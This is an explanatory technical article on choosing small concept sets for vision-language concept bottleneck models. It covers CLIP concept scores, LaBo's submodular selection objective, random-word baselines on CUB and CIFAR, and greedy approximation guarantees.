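# Choosing Small Concept Subsets for Vision-Language Concept Bottlenecks

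## What is a vision-language concept bottleneck, and why must its concepts be selected?

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input using only its scores on human-readable concepts. A bird classifier, for example, might score a photograph on phrases such as "red beak" and "white chest", then predict the species from those scores. The term dates from 2020, when Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained such models on images that people had already labeled with the concepts. Vision-language concept bottlenecks don't need these labels, because a language model writes the phrases and a vision-language model, trained on captioned images, measures how well each phrase fits each image.

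Research on concept bottlenecks has grown quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, of which two appeared in 2020 and 50 in 2025. Over 80% deal only with images. Recent work relies heavily on the vision-language model CLIP to encode the images and on language models to supply the concept vocabulary. The final step is usually a linear layer, which computes a set of weighted sums.

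Concept bottlenecks are attractive because a user can read the scores behind a prediction, correct a wrong score by hand and get a new prediction without retraining, or trace a mistake to either a bad score or a bad weight. This only works if a person can read through the list of concepts. Knab and colleagues therefore ask for a concept set that is sufficient for the task and small enough to inspect, and they list balancing the two among the field's open problems.

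### From a photograph to a species

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length. That length is 512 in the ViT-B/32 version and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14. For each batch of N pairs, training makes the image and text embeddings of each true pair point in more similar directions, and those of the N² − N false pairings point in less similar directions. With N at 32,768, each batch has more than a billion false pairings.

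The measure of "same direction" is cosine similarity. For an image embedding x and a phrase embedding t,

score = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖),

where x · t is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This number is the concept score. Since the text encoder accepts any phrase, anyone can score a new concept on a million images without annotating one of them.

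The usual test dataset is CUB, a collection of bird photographs. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 11,788 pictures of 200 species gathered from Flickr, with about 60 for most species. Paid online workers annotated each picture for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Birds are hard to classify because some species, including many sparrows, look nearly identical even to expert bird watchers, while a single species can look very different when flying, swimming or half hidden by a branch. A concept like "brown" does little to separate sparrows. Caltech, which hosts the data, warns that CUB shares images with ImageNet, a much larger collection used to train many vision networks, so some test photographs may not be new to those networks.

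The example below uses a photograph of an Arctic tern. The phrases come from a bottleneck that Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues built for CUB with their LaBo method (*Language in a Bottle*, 2022). The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Phrase | Concept score | Weight for Arctic tern | Score × weight | Weight for white pelican | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "small white bird with a black cap" | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.224 | 0.1 | 0.028 |
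| "bill is huge and yellow" | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.8 | 0.152 |
| "red and black bill" | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Total | | | 0.265 | | 0.202 |

The tern has the higher total, mostly because of the black cap, so the model predicts a tern. A real model computes 200 such totals and picks the largest. In LaBo, both CLIP encoders stay fixed, and training on labelled photographs adjusts only the weights. The standard comparison is a linear probe, which applies a linear layer directly to the image embedding, without concepts. With all the training images of CUB, Yang and colleagues measured 81.9% accuracy for LaBo and 84.5% for the linear probe, so using named concepts as inputs lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

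A concept's score may not measure exactly what its name describes. The score is a similarity, so 0.28 does not mean a 28% chance that the bird has a black cap. Scores for related concepts also tend to rise and fall together. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) found that CLIP scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" were strongly correlated on pictures of cats, dogs and cars. The tail score went up even on pictures showing only a cat's face. A score may also carry information about the class that the phrase does not mention, which is known as label leakage.

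### Where the phrases come from

LaBo gets its vocabulary from the language model GPT-3. For each class, Yang and colleagues used five prompts, asking what the class looks like and then about its appearance, colour, pattern and shape, and collected 500 sentences. This took about five minutes per class and cost about 20 cents. They then used T5, a smaller language model they had trained on 500 examples annotated by hand, to cut the sentences into short phrases. For example, it extracts "brown" and "white chest" from "The hen is brown and has a white chest".

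Some phrases still contain the name of the class, and a bottleneck that used the concept "looks like an Arctic tern" would not explain its prediction. LaBo replaces class names with a general word, changing "the orange dahlia" to "the flower", for example. It also deletes phrases that contain every word of a multi-word class name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for the class carrot cake.

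The candidate pool is the set of phrases from which the bottleneck's concepts are chosen. For CUB, it starts from 200 × 500 = 100,000 sentences of mixed quality. GPT-3 described the computer device when the class "mouse" meant the animal. In the finished LaBo model, one of the three highest-weighted concepts for the Arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", which may well be true of terns but can't be seen in a photograph. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, where the language-model concepts for a dataset of skin lesions included "warm to the touch".

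Yang and colleagues also asked human annotators to review the concepts that, after selection, carried the most weight in the predictions. On average across 11 datasets, the annotators marked 4.8% of these concepts as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they did not know.

### Ten thousand phrases, and the search for fewer

By default, LaBo keeps 50 concepts per class. For 200 bird species, that makes 10,000 concepts, and a linear layer with a weight for every pair of concept and species has two million weights. At ten seconds a phrase, reading the list once would take nearly 28 hours. Checking the concepts would take longer, because someone has to look at the images that score highly on each one and decide whether they show what the phrase describes.

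Large vocabularies take longer to read. They also bring duplicates, which complicate debugging and correction, as *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) points out. If 20 phrases describe the same black cap and a user corrects the score of one, the other 19 still push the prediction the old way. Stammer, Rao and colleagues also consider it feasible for a person to check the names of a few dozen concepts, but not thousands, so a person or an algorithm has to decide which few to keep.

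The problem has a compact statement. Write S for the candidate pool, C for the chosen set and K for the concept budget, the total number of concepts allowed. The task is to choose C ⊆ S with |C| = K so as to solve

minimise over C and f: average of L( f(s_C(x)), y ),

where s_C(x) is the list of K concept scores for image x, f is the linear layer, y is the true class, and L is a penalty for wrong predictions. Yang and colleagues add a term to this formula that rewards the quality of the set itself. In practice they choose the set first and train the layer afterwards.

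Testing every possible set of phrases would take too long. There are about 2.3 × 10⁶⁹ ways to pick 50 phrases for a single species from a list of 500, and testing one properly requires training a linear layer on it. At a billion combinations a second, testing them all would take about 7 × 10⁵² years. The search also can't be split into 200 separate problems, one per species, because how much "black cap" helps to recognise terns depends on which phrases the bottleneck already contains for telling terns from gulls. Every usable method therefore takes a shortcut. LaBo adds phrases one by one, using a formula that favours distinctive and varied phrases.

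### Three different "numbers of concepts"

Papers in this field often advertise a small number of concepts, and it pays to ask which number they mean.

The concept budget K is the total number of concepts in the bottleneck, and so the number there are to audit before anyone relies on the model. The number of concepts chosen for each class is k. If N classes share no concepts, K = N × k, so a k of 50 gives 10,000 concepts for the 200 classes of CUB and 50,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

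Neither figure measures how many concepts matter in a single decision. In LaBo, all 10,000 phrases can affect the Arctic tern's total, not just the 50 chosen for it, because the linear layer gives the tern a weight on every phrase. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proposes a measure that accounts for these weights, the Number of Effective Concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. It recommends a value of five, on the grounds that a user can easily inspect five concepts.

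They also tested whether it is enough to train a dense model and then display its top five concepts. On CUB, they deleted all but the five largest weights for each class and measured how many predictions changed. LaBo's predictions changed on 81.40% of images, so its top five concepts would have been a poor account of what the full model was computing. Their own model's predictions changed on only 0.12% of images, but they had trained it to use five weights per class on average, so there was little to delete. The test also does not show whether five concepts could have sufficed for LaBo, because they did not retrain the remaining weights.

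Counting weights also has a drawback, because it includes every concept a class uses, even though a single image may need only some of them. De Santis and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's pineapple class, which includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field. Recognising both takes a varied vocabulary, but a low weight count leaves little room for one. In a task with three classes, an average of five nonzero weights per class limits the whole bottleneck to 15 concepts. De Santis and colleagues instead propose the Number of Contributing Concepts, which counts the concepts that matter for each image. It multiplies each concept's score by its weight, ignores the sign, and finds the smallest number of concepts that together supply a fixed share of the total, usually 95%. They report the average over images and classes. In the tern example above, the black cap supplies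 85% of the tern's total and the two largest contributions supply 93%, so it takes three concepts to reach 95%.

A model can contain many more concepts than are needed to explain one prediction. De Santis and colleagues built a CUB model with 278 concepts, which they drew from the internal features of an existing network instead of a language model's suggestions. They tuned it so that about five concepts explained 95% of a class's total. Auditing the whole model still requires examining all 278, even though a single prediction can be checked with about five.

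### What a good set should do

Yang and colleagues set criteria for a bottleneck's concepts, and most later work uses similar ones. The concepts should be short enough to read, recognisable to CLIP in an image, and useful for distinguishing between classes. They should also cover the different ways a class can look without repeating each other. Ranking phrases one at a time risks such repetition, because the 50 best phrases for a tern could all describe its cap.

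These aims conflict. Knab and colleagues describe the central tension as between completeness, where the concepts capture everything relevant to the task, and redundancy, which increases as the set grows. LaBo's human evaluation revealed a less obvious conflict. Selecting for distinctive and varied phrases produced more specific ones, which CLIP had more difficulty matching to the right images. For example, "white bird" is easy to recognise but fits dozens of species, and a phrase that identifies one species of tern may describe a detail that CLIP scores badly.

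Accurate prediction is the easiest of these aims to measure, but for large sets it is weak evidence that the concepts are good. LaBo's default bottleneck for CUB turns an embedding of 768 numbers into 10,000 concept scores. Because this layer is so much wider than its input, it can preserve nearly all the information in the embedding, whichever phrases are used as concepts.

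## Why do random words work as well as chosen concepts when there are many of them?

A concept bottleneck can classify images accurately even with nonsense concepts, if it has enough of them. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* by replacing a language model's phrases with random English words.

### The random-word experiment

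Yan and colleagues scored images with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 512 numbers, and trained a linear layer on the scores. They compared three vocabularies on CUB. The first came from GPT-3 and contained descriptions such as "distinctive white throat". For the second, they strung together one to five random English words. The third consisted of near-synonyms made by putting one to three random colours before "wings", such as "red wings" or "yellow wings".

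With a concept budget of K = 512, the random words were about as accurate as the GPT-3 phrases. Halving the budget to 256 lowered their accuracy only slightly, but at K = 64 it was far lower. The wing colours lost information at large budgets but did better than random words at small ones.

With 512 concepts, the average accuracy gap between random words and GPT-3 phrases was under one percentage point across the eight datasets in the study. The widest gap was on CUB, a bird dataset, where random words reached 64.79% and GPT-3 phrases 67.64%. On Stanford Cars the figures were 75.09% and 75.13%, and on Food-101 random words were marginally ahead. With only four concepts, the average gap was about 13 points. On CUB, four random phrases gave 2.42% and four GPT-3 phrases 12.98%, while guessing among the 200 species would give 0.5%.

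Some of the 13-point difference in the small-budget comparison may come from selection rather than meaning. Yan and colleagues picked the GPT-3 phrases with their own method, which uses the image labels, but did not select the random ones.

### How nonsense preserves an image embedding

Each phrase embedding is a direction, and the concept score measures how far the image embedding extends along that direction. With enough different directions, the scores determine the embedding completely.

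Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose an image embedding is (0.8, 0.6). One phrase points in the direction (1, 0), so its score is 0.8, the first number of the embedding. Another phrase points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A linear layer can now recover the second number by giving the two scores weights of −0.75 and 1.25:

−0.75 × 0.8 + 1.25 × 0.96 = 0.6.

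The same two weights work for every image. They depend on the directions of the phrases' embeddings, and random phrases such as "foot loud" and "river bright stone" would work just as well.

In general, let T be a table with K rows, one for each phrase embedding, and d columns. For an image embedding x, scaled to length 1, the list of concept scores is Tx. A linear layer with weights W then computes

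W(Tx) = (WT)x,

which is a linear classifier applied directly to the embedding, with WT as its weights. The phrases affect the predictions only by limiting which weights WT can equal. If d of the phrases are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, there is no limit at all. The bottleneck can then copy any linear probe exactly. With fewer than d phrases, it can use only weights built from the directions it has, and it loses whatever part of the probe's weights lies outside them.

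This explains why 512 random words worked so well in a 512-dimensional embedding. Yan and colleagues conjectured that the embeddings of random phrases are nearly at right angles to one another. Right angles make the recovery easy, but it only requires the embeddings to be linearly independent.

Near-synonyms make it harder to recover the information in an image. The embeddings of "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions, so a linear layer would have to magnify tiny differences between their scores to recover the rest of the information. In practice, much of it is lost. But the remaining directions relate to a bird's colour, which is probably why the wing phrases beat random words when the bottleneck has only a few concepts.

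### A bound on the error

Srivastava and colleagues proved a version of this argument that also covers budgets below d. They considered an arbitrary linear function of the embedding z,

f(z) = wᵀz + b,

such as the total that a linear probe computes for one species. They replaced the concept layer with K random directions, drawing every entry independently from a standard normal distribution, and asked how well a linear function of the K resulting scores can approximate f. Let E(K) be the squared error of the best approximation, averaged over images and over draws of the directions. Their Theorem 4.1 gives

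E(K) ≤ λmax (1 − K/d) ‖w‖² when K < d,

E(K) = 0 when K ≥ d.

Here λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the embeddings' covariance matrix. It equals the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most.

The proof has three steps:

1. Choose the constant term of the approximation so that its average equals the average of f. The remaining error is the variance of (w − v)ᵀz, where v is the weight vector that the bottleneck manages to build from its K directions. This variance is at most λmax ‖w − v‖².
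2. Take v to be the projection of w onto the space that the K directions span. The remainder w − v is then the part of w at right angles to that space.
3. Gaussian directions favour no orientation, so on average every one of the d dimensions holds an equal share, ‖w‖²/d, of the squared length of w. The bottleneck misses d − K dimensions, so the expected squared length of the remainder is (1 − K/d)‖w‖².

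Once K reaches d, the random directions span the whole space with probability 1, and nothing remains.

For d = 512, the factor (1 − K/d) is 0.9375 at K = 32, 0.5 at K = 256 and 0 at K = 512. The bound falls linearly with K, so each added random direction lowers it by the same amount. For a classifier with several classes, the errors in each class's total add up.

### Where real bottlenecks depart from the theorem

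Accuracy rises much faster than this straight line suggests. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) repeated the random-word test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes such as cats and trucks, again with 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings. The accuracies below are averaged over three runs and shown next to the factor from the theorem.

| Random phrases (K) | Factor 1 − K/512 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
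|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.984 | 63.46% |
| 16 | 0.969 | 72.02% |
| 32 | 0.938 | 84.01% |
| 64 | 0.875 | 89.78% |
| 128 | 0.750 | 91.26% |
| 256 | 0.500 | 92.25% |
| 512 | 0 | 92.63% |

A linear probe reached 94.59% in the main comparison. With 64 random phrases, the bound falls by only an eighth, yet the bottleneck scores within five percentage points of the probe.

One reason is that the bound pessimistically assumes the embeddings vary as much in every missing dimension as they do in their most variable direction. The totals can also be far off without reducing accuracy, as long as the correct class still has the highest one.

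Another possible explanation, from *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026), is that the embeddings of real images occupy only a small part of the space available to them. If they all lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random directions are enough to reconstruct every embedding exactly, however large d is. For embeddings on a curved surface, the paper uses an extension of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about how well random projections preserve distances between points. The number of projections needed then depends mainly on the dimension and shape of the surface, although undoing the projection may require a more flexible classifier than a linear layer.

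Other departures from the theorem make random words less effective. The theorem assumes Gaussian directions, but phrase embeddings are not Gaussian. Yan and colleagues note that CLIP scores are all positive, whereas a Gaussian direction would give an image a negative score half the time. Phrase embeddings must therefore be concentrated in one part of the space. They can still be independent, but recovering the image takes larger and more precisely balanced weights. The theorem shows only that such weights exist, and ordinary training may stop before finding them. This could be why 512 random phrases still fell about two points short of the probe on CIFAR-10.

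The theorem also assumes that the linear layer can use any weights. A layer restricted to positive weights could not carry out the two-dimensional recovery above, which needs a weight of −0.75. Requiring most weights to be zero also limits the layer. Srivastava and colleagues tested 512 random directions on CUB, allowing an average of five nonzero weights per class. With a CLIP image encoder, the random directions reached 25.37% accuracy, compared with 60.38% for their own VLG-CBM, whose concept layer learns from the output of an object detector.

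However, sparse weights don't always reveal that a bottleneck's concepts are meaningless. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network already trained to recognise the CUB species, random directions reached 68.91% accuracy under the same restriction. Label-Free CBM, an earlier method with named concepts, reached only 53.51%, and VLG-CBM reached 75.79%. A network trained on these species presumably already represents photographs of the same species similarly, so the classifier needs little additional information from the concepts.

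Random names can also work for a reason unrelated to the number of directions. De Santis and colleagues gave the concepts in VLG-CBM meaningless names such as "bird pizza" and found that it still classified some images correctly from one or two concepts. They trace this to label leakage, since VLG-CBM annotates its training images in a way that lets information about the class into the scores.

### Random words in prompts are a different case

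A better-known result about CLIP and random words sounds similar but has a different explanation. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim et al., 2023) studied zero-shot classification, in which CLIP compares an image with a prompt for each class and picks the closest, without training on labelled images. Earlier work had improved the prompts by adding descriptions from GPT-3, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", and averaging over several descriptions. The paper's method, WaffleCLIP, replaced the descriptions with random words and characters.

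Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% with plain prompts, 58.56% with GPT-3 descriptions and 58.57% with WaffleCLIP. All of these prompts include the class name, which already identifies the class, and WaffleCLIP's random words add variation around it. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging, because many slightly different prompts give a steadier estimate of what CLIP associates with the class name.

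A concept bottleneck doesn't use class names, so its trained linear layer has to learn what each concept score implies about the class. Yan and colleagues measured how much this layer matters on Stanford Cars. Zero-shot CLIP got 57.87% with class names and 5.42% with GPT-3 attributes in their place, while a bottleneck with 512 attributes and a trained linear layer got 74.67%. WaffleCLIP's success therefore isn't evidence of how many concepts a bottleneck needs, and the random-bottleneck theorem doesn't explain WaffleCLIP.

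### What accuracy reveals about the concepts

LaBo uses 10,000 phrases for CUB, 13 times as many as the theorem requires for an embedding of 768 numbers. High accuracy at that size shows that the image encoder is good and that the phrases point in enough different directions, but it gives little evidence about whether the phrases were well chosen.

The explanations also get worse. When 10,000 scores are computed from 768 numbers, the weights for each class can change in at least 10,000 − 768 = 9,232 independent directions without affecting any prediction. Two models could therefore give identical answers on every possible image while placing their largest weights on entirely different phrases. The phrases a user sees at the top would then depend on training details such as the starting weights or the penalty on large weights.

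Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether methods with meaningful concepts do better than random directions given the same budget. On CIFAR-100, several published methods were only marginally more accurate than random directions. They then used synthetic images for which the true concepts are known. Each image shows a single object with a shape, a colour and a texture, and there are 36 classes, so guessing gives about 3% accuracy. VLG-CBM classified these images perfectly with its trained final layer. When they replaced that layer with a fixed rule that derives the class from the concepts as named, such as "red", "striped" and "square", accuracy fell to 4%.

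The trained layer had evidently learned to use the scores in a way that had little to do with their names. This is a hard test for VLG-CBM, because its object detector was trained on natural photographs and these images show geometric shapes on a white background. Still, the complete model's perfect accuracy did not reveal the problem.

### How much the choice of concepts can matter

Two linear layers in a row amount to one, a weakness that Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call the "linearity problem" in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained linear bottlenecks on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using either random strings of letters or words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law as concepts. Both vocabularies gave accuracies above 85%. They conclude that such a model behaves independently of its concepts, but this is true only when the concepts span enough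 directions. The results with 4 or 64 random phrases show that a linear bottleneck can depend strongly on its vocabulary when the budget is small.

Tapli and colleagues' remedy is a non-linear step inside the layer that predicts the concept scores. With this change, irrelevant concepts reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, and the results varied more from run to run. The change also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts from 87.96% to 82.27%, though training the model to imitate a linear probe recovered about three of those points. A non-linear step does not in itself destroy information. Schmalwasser and colleagues' reconstruction still works when the scores pass through a reversible function, provided the classifier can undo it. Tapli and colleagues want further tests for leakage in the models trained to imitate a probe.

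They also propose judging a vocabulary before training anything. Their measure takes the 100 highest concept scores for an image, converts them into proportions that add up to 1, and computes the entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate. With a vision-language model called SAIL, relevant concepts for ImageNet100 scored 3.660 and Roman law scored 4.504, out of a maximum of 4.605. The measure is much less useful with CLIP. The two vocabularies scored 4.479 and 4.480 on ImageNet100, and on CUB Roman law scored slightly better than the bird attributes.

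A simpler check is to train the same model on the same number of random phrases. Wang and Paschke did this for LaBo on five datasets, allowing two concepts per class, except on CIFAR-10, where they allowed 60 in total.

| Dataset | K | Random phrases | LaBo | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 94.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 77.53% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 95.00% |
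| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% | 75.25% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 71.68% |

LaBo's phrases outperformed nonsense by about one point on TinyImageNet and by 13 on CUB, even though both datasets have 200 classes and the budget was the same. Bird species differ in small details, so the few directions that separate two sparrow species may matter more than the many that random words happen to cover.

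The CUB result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which random words trailed by under three points at K = 512 and lost little at 256. Both studies used the same version of CLIP and random phrases of one to five words, but their training differed. Yan and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 passes over the training images, while Wang and Paschke allowed 200 and stopped after five passes without improvement. Longer training would give the linear layer more time to learn the finely balanced weights that random phrases require, but neither group tested this.

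Wang and Paschke also tried splitting the bottleneck into a decision tree with four branching points and dividing the concepts among them. On CIFAR-10, this tree reached only 76.46% with 60 random phrases, compared with 91.59% with 60 phrases selected from LaBo's pool. Each branching point used about 15 phrases, too few for random directions to preserve much of the embedding.

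## How does a submodular objective trade discriminability against coverage?

LaBo chooses phrases with a formula that scores a whole set at once. A set scores well if its phrases separate the classes and together represent most of what GPT-3 wrote about the class. Yang and colleagues apply the formula to each class separately, which keeps the search manageable. However, this means that LaBo selects phrases for terns, for example, without regard to those already selected for gulls.

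### The two terms

For a class y with the pool S_y, LaBo looks for the set C_y of k phrases that maximises

F(C_y) = α · Σ_{c ∈ C_y} D(c) + β · Σ_{s ∈ S_y} max_{c ∈ C_y} φ(s, c).

D(c) is the discriminability of phrase c, the sum over φ is the coverage of the pool, and the weights α and β set how much each term counts.

Discriminability takes three steps to compute:

1. For every class, average the phrase's concept score over the training images of that class.
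2. Divide each average by the total over all classes, which gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1.
3. Compute D(c) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is the entropy of the shares with a minus sign in front.

Entropy is highest when all shares are equal, so D is lowest for a phrase that fits every class equally well and rises towards 0 as the scores concentrate on a single class.

Entropy does not depend on which class has the large share. If CLIP matches a phrase from the tiger's pool mostly with zebras, that phrase gets the same D as one that fits tigers equally well. LaBo relies on the pool to keep the phrases relevant. D is also high for any phrase that effectively names a class, because that phrase's scores are concentrated too.

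LaBo computes coverage by matching each phrase in the pool to the most similar chosen phrase and adding up the similarities. Similarity, φ, is the cosine similarity between the two text embeddings, so a chosen phrase counts 1 for itself. Because coverage is a sum, it can be high even when one odd phrase is far from everything chosen, provided the rest of the pool is well represented. This is probably an advantage when the odd phrase is nonsense, but it doesn't match Yang and colleagues' description of coverage as minimising the largest distance between the pool and the chosen set.

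### Four phrases about tigers

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. It has three classes, a pool of four phrases for tigers, and k = 2.

| Phrase | Tiger | Leopard | Lion | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: "orange coat with black stripes" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.639 |
| b: "black stripes on orange fur" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.802 |
| c: "four legs" | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.099 |
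| d: "white patches above the eyes" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.030 |

Phrases a and b mean the same thing and have a text similarity of 0.95. Phrase c has a similarity of 0.3 to both a and b, phrase d has a similarity of 0.4 to both, and the similarity between c and d is 0.5.

For the pair a and d, coverage is 1 for a, 0.95 for b (its nearest chosen phrase is a), 0.5 for c (nearest to d) and 1 for d, for a total of 3.45. The table gives the same calculation for every pair, with α = β = 1.

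| Pair | Sum of D | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | −1.441 | 2.70 | 1.259 |
| a, c | −1.738 | 3.45 | 1.712 |
| a, d | −1.669 | 3.45 | 1.781 |
| b, c | −1.900 | 3.45 | 1.550 |
| b, d | −1.831 | 3.45 | 1.619 |
| c, d | −2.128 | 2.80 | 0.672 |

Discriminability alone selects a and b, which both describe stripes. Four pairs tie for the best coverage, including two that contain "four legs". The joint objective selects a and d, combining the best description of the stripes with a different feature that still helps to recognise a tiger.

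This outcome depends on the weights. The pair a and b scores 0.228 higher in discriminability than a and d but 0.75 lower in coverage, so the near-duplicates score higher overall once α is more than about 3.3 times β. The formula allows duplicates, but they add very little coverage.

### What greedy selection guarantees

With four phrases, it is easy to check every pair. Real pools are too large for this, so LaBo uses greedy selection, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the phrase that raises F the most. Choosing 50 phrases from 500 this way means computing 23,775 gains, while an exhaustive search would have to check 2.3 × 10⁶⁹ possible sets.

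Greedy selection works well on submodular functions, which have diminishing returns. If A is a subset of B and c is a phrase outside both, then

F(A ∪ {c}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {c}) − F(B).

Coverage has this property because a new phrase improves coverage only for pool phrases that are closer to it than to anything already chosen, and there are fewer of those as the set grows. In the example, b adds 2.65 to coverage on its own, but only 0.05 once a is in the set. The discriminability term also satisfies the inequality because it is a plain sum, so each phrase adds the same amount no matter when it is chosen.

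Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (1978) that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The proof assumes that F is submodular, is 0 for the empty set, and is monotone, meaning that adding an item never lowers it. Let O be the best set of k phrases and S the set that greedy selection has built so far.

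1. By monotonicity, F(O) ≤ F(O ∪ S).
2. By diminishing returns, adding all k phrases of O to S raises F by at most k times the largest gain that any single phrase offers now.
3. Greedy selection takes that largest gain, so its next step closes at least 1/k of the gap between F(S) and F(O).
4. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ F(O), which is less than F(O)/e.

For k = 50, the exact bound is 63.6%. For k = 2 it is 75%.

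The function is not monotone as written, although Yang and colleagues call it that. Negative entropy is never above zero, so each added phrase lowers the discriminability sum or leaves it unchanged, and the gain in coverage may not offset the loss. In the tiger example, greedy selection first takes phrase a, for a total of 2.011. The best second phrase is d, which adds 0.8 through coverage but subtracts 1.030 through discriminability, so the total falls to 1.781.

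Adding log N to each D(c), where N is the number of classes, makes F monotone as long as the similarities in the coverage term are not negative. This works because entropy can't exceed log N, so D(c) + log N is never negative. Every set of k phrases gains the same αk log N, so the best set of that size stays the same and greedy selection makes the same choices in the same order. With three classes, log N is 1.099, and adding d now raises the total by 0.869.

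The 63% then applies to the repaired total. Subtracting the constant again gives a weaker statement about the original one:

F(greedy) ≥ (1 − 1/e) F(best) − αk log N / e.

*Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) gives an algorithm for objectives that can go negative because they subtract a penalty from a benefit. LaBo's original sum has this form if coverage is the benefit and entropy the penalty. The algorithm, "distorted greedy", counts only part of each item's benefit in the early steps and rejects any item whose penalty exceeds that part. In the tiger example, it selects only phrase a. That is the right answer if the set may have up to two phrases, but LaBo requires exactly k, so adding log N suits it better.

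*Curvature Beyond Positivity* (2026) extends the guarantee to every submodular function, including those with negative values, by adding a pruning step to greedy selection. The bound depends on curvature, a measure of how strongly returns diminish. For monotone functions, the bound rises from 1 − 1/e at full curvature to 1 when the function is a plain sum. LaBo's objective becomes a plain sum when β = 0, so greedy selection finds the best set by taking the phrases with the highest D.

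These guarantees limit how far F falls short of its maximum, but they don't cover accuracy. Whether a high F makes a good bottleneck has to be tested experimentally.

### Why α is ten million

The shares in the tiger example are far more uneven than those CLIP produces. If "small white bird with a black cap" averages 0.28 on its own species and 0.22 on each of the others, its shares across three classes are 0.389, 0.306 and 0.306. D + log N is then 0.007, compared with 0.460 for the tiger's stripes, and with 200 classes it drops to 0.00017. If the two terms were weighted equally, coverage would determine almost the entire selection.

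The weights Yang and colleagues chose, tuned separately for each dataset and amount of training data, correct for this. The tuned α is 10⁷ for most datasets and 10⁸ for ImageNet, while β lies between 0 and 15. An α of 10⁷ turns 0.00017 into 1,700. Coverage of a pool of 500 phrases can't exceed 500, so with β = 10 the coverage term is at most 5,000, and the two terms are similar in size. ImageNet may need the larger α because it has 1,000 classes, which spreads the shares even more thinly.

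The ratio of α to β is therefore a poor guide to which aim matters more. But with the full training sets of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the tuned β is 0, so LaBo ranks phrases there by discriminability alone.

### How much accuracy the selection adds

Yang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing 50 phrases per class from the same pools. The figures are average accuracies (%) over 11 datasets.

| Selection method | 1 training image per class | 4 | 16 | All |
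|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases from the class's pool | 59.24 | 70.42 | 78.29 | 85.06 |
| Highest average score on the class | 54.59 | 67.17 | 77.32 | 84.88 |
| Coverage only | 59.73 | 70.82 | 78.90 | 85.60 |
| Discriminability only | 60.99 | 70.93 | 77.90 | 85.31 |
| Both | 63.03 | 71.88 | 79.10 | 85.71 |

The joint objective was the most accurate throughout, but its lead over random selection shrank from 3.8 points with one image per class to 0.65 points with all the data, where it beat coverage alone by 0.11 points. Choosing the phrases that best match the class was worse than choosing at random, presumably because the best matches tend to repeat each other or also fit other classes. Discriminability alone also did worse than random selection with 16 images per class.

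The lead probably shrinks because of how LaBo trains its final layer. Each class starts with higher weights on its own selected phrases. Training on one photograph per class can't move these weights far, so a poor phrase keeps its influence, but training on thousands of photographs can make that influence negligible.

Some of the 3.8 points may come from the extra labelled data used for tuning. The joint objective's weights were tuned with a grid search of five runs on a separate development set, while random selection had no weights to tune. For CUB, the development set held 2,000 labelled photographs, ten times as many as the 200 used for training in the one-image setting.

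All five methods also kept 50 phrases per class, a size at which even random phrases do well, so the comparison doesn't show how much selection would matter with only a few phrases per class, where LaBo's accuracy is lower.

### What people made of the selected phrases

In LaBo's human evaluation, 477 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers also judged how well the phrases fitted images. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues took 20 classes and the five highest-weighted phrases for each class. A worker saw a phrase with ten images and marked the images that the phrase described.

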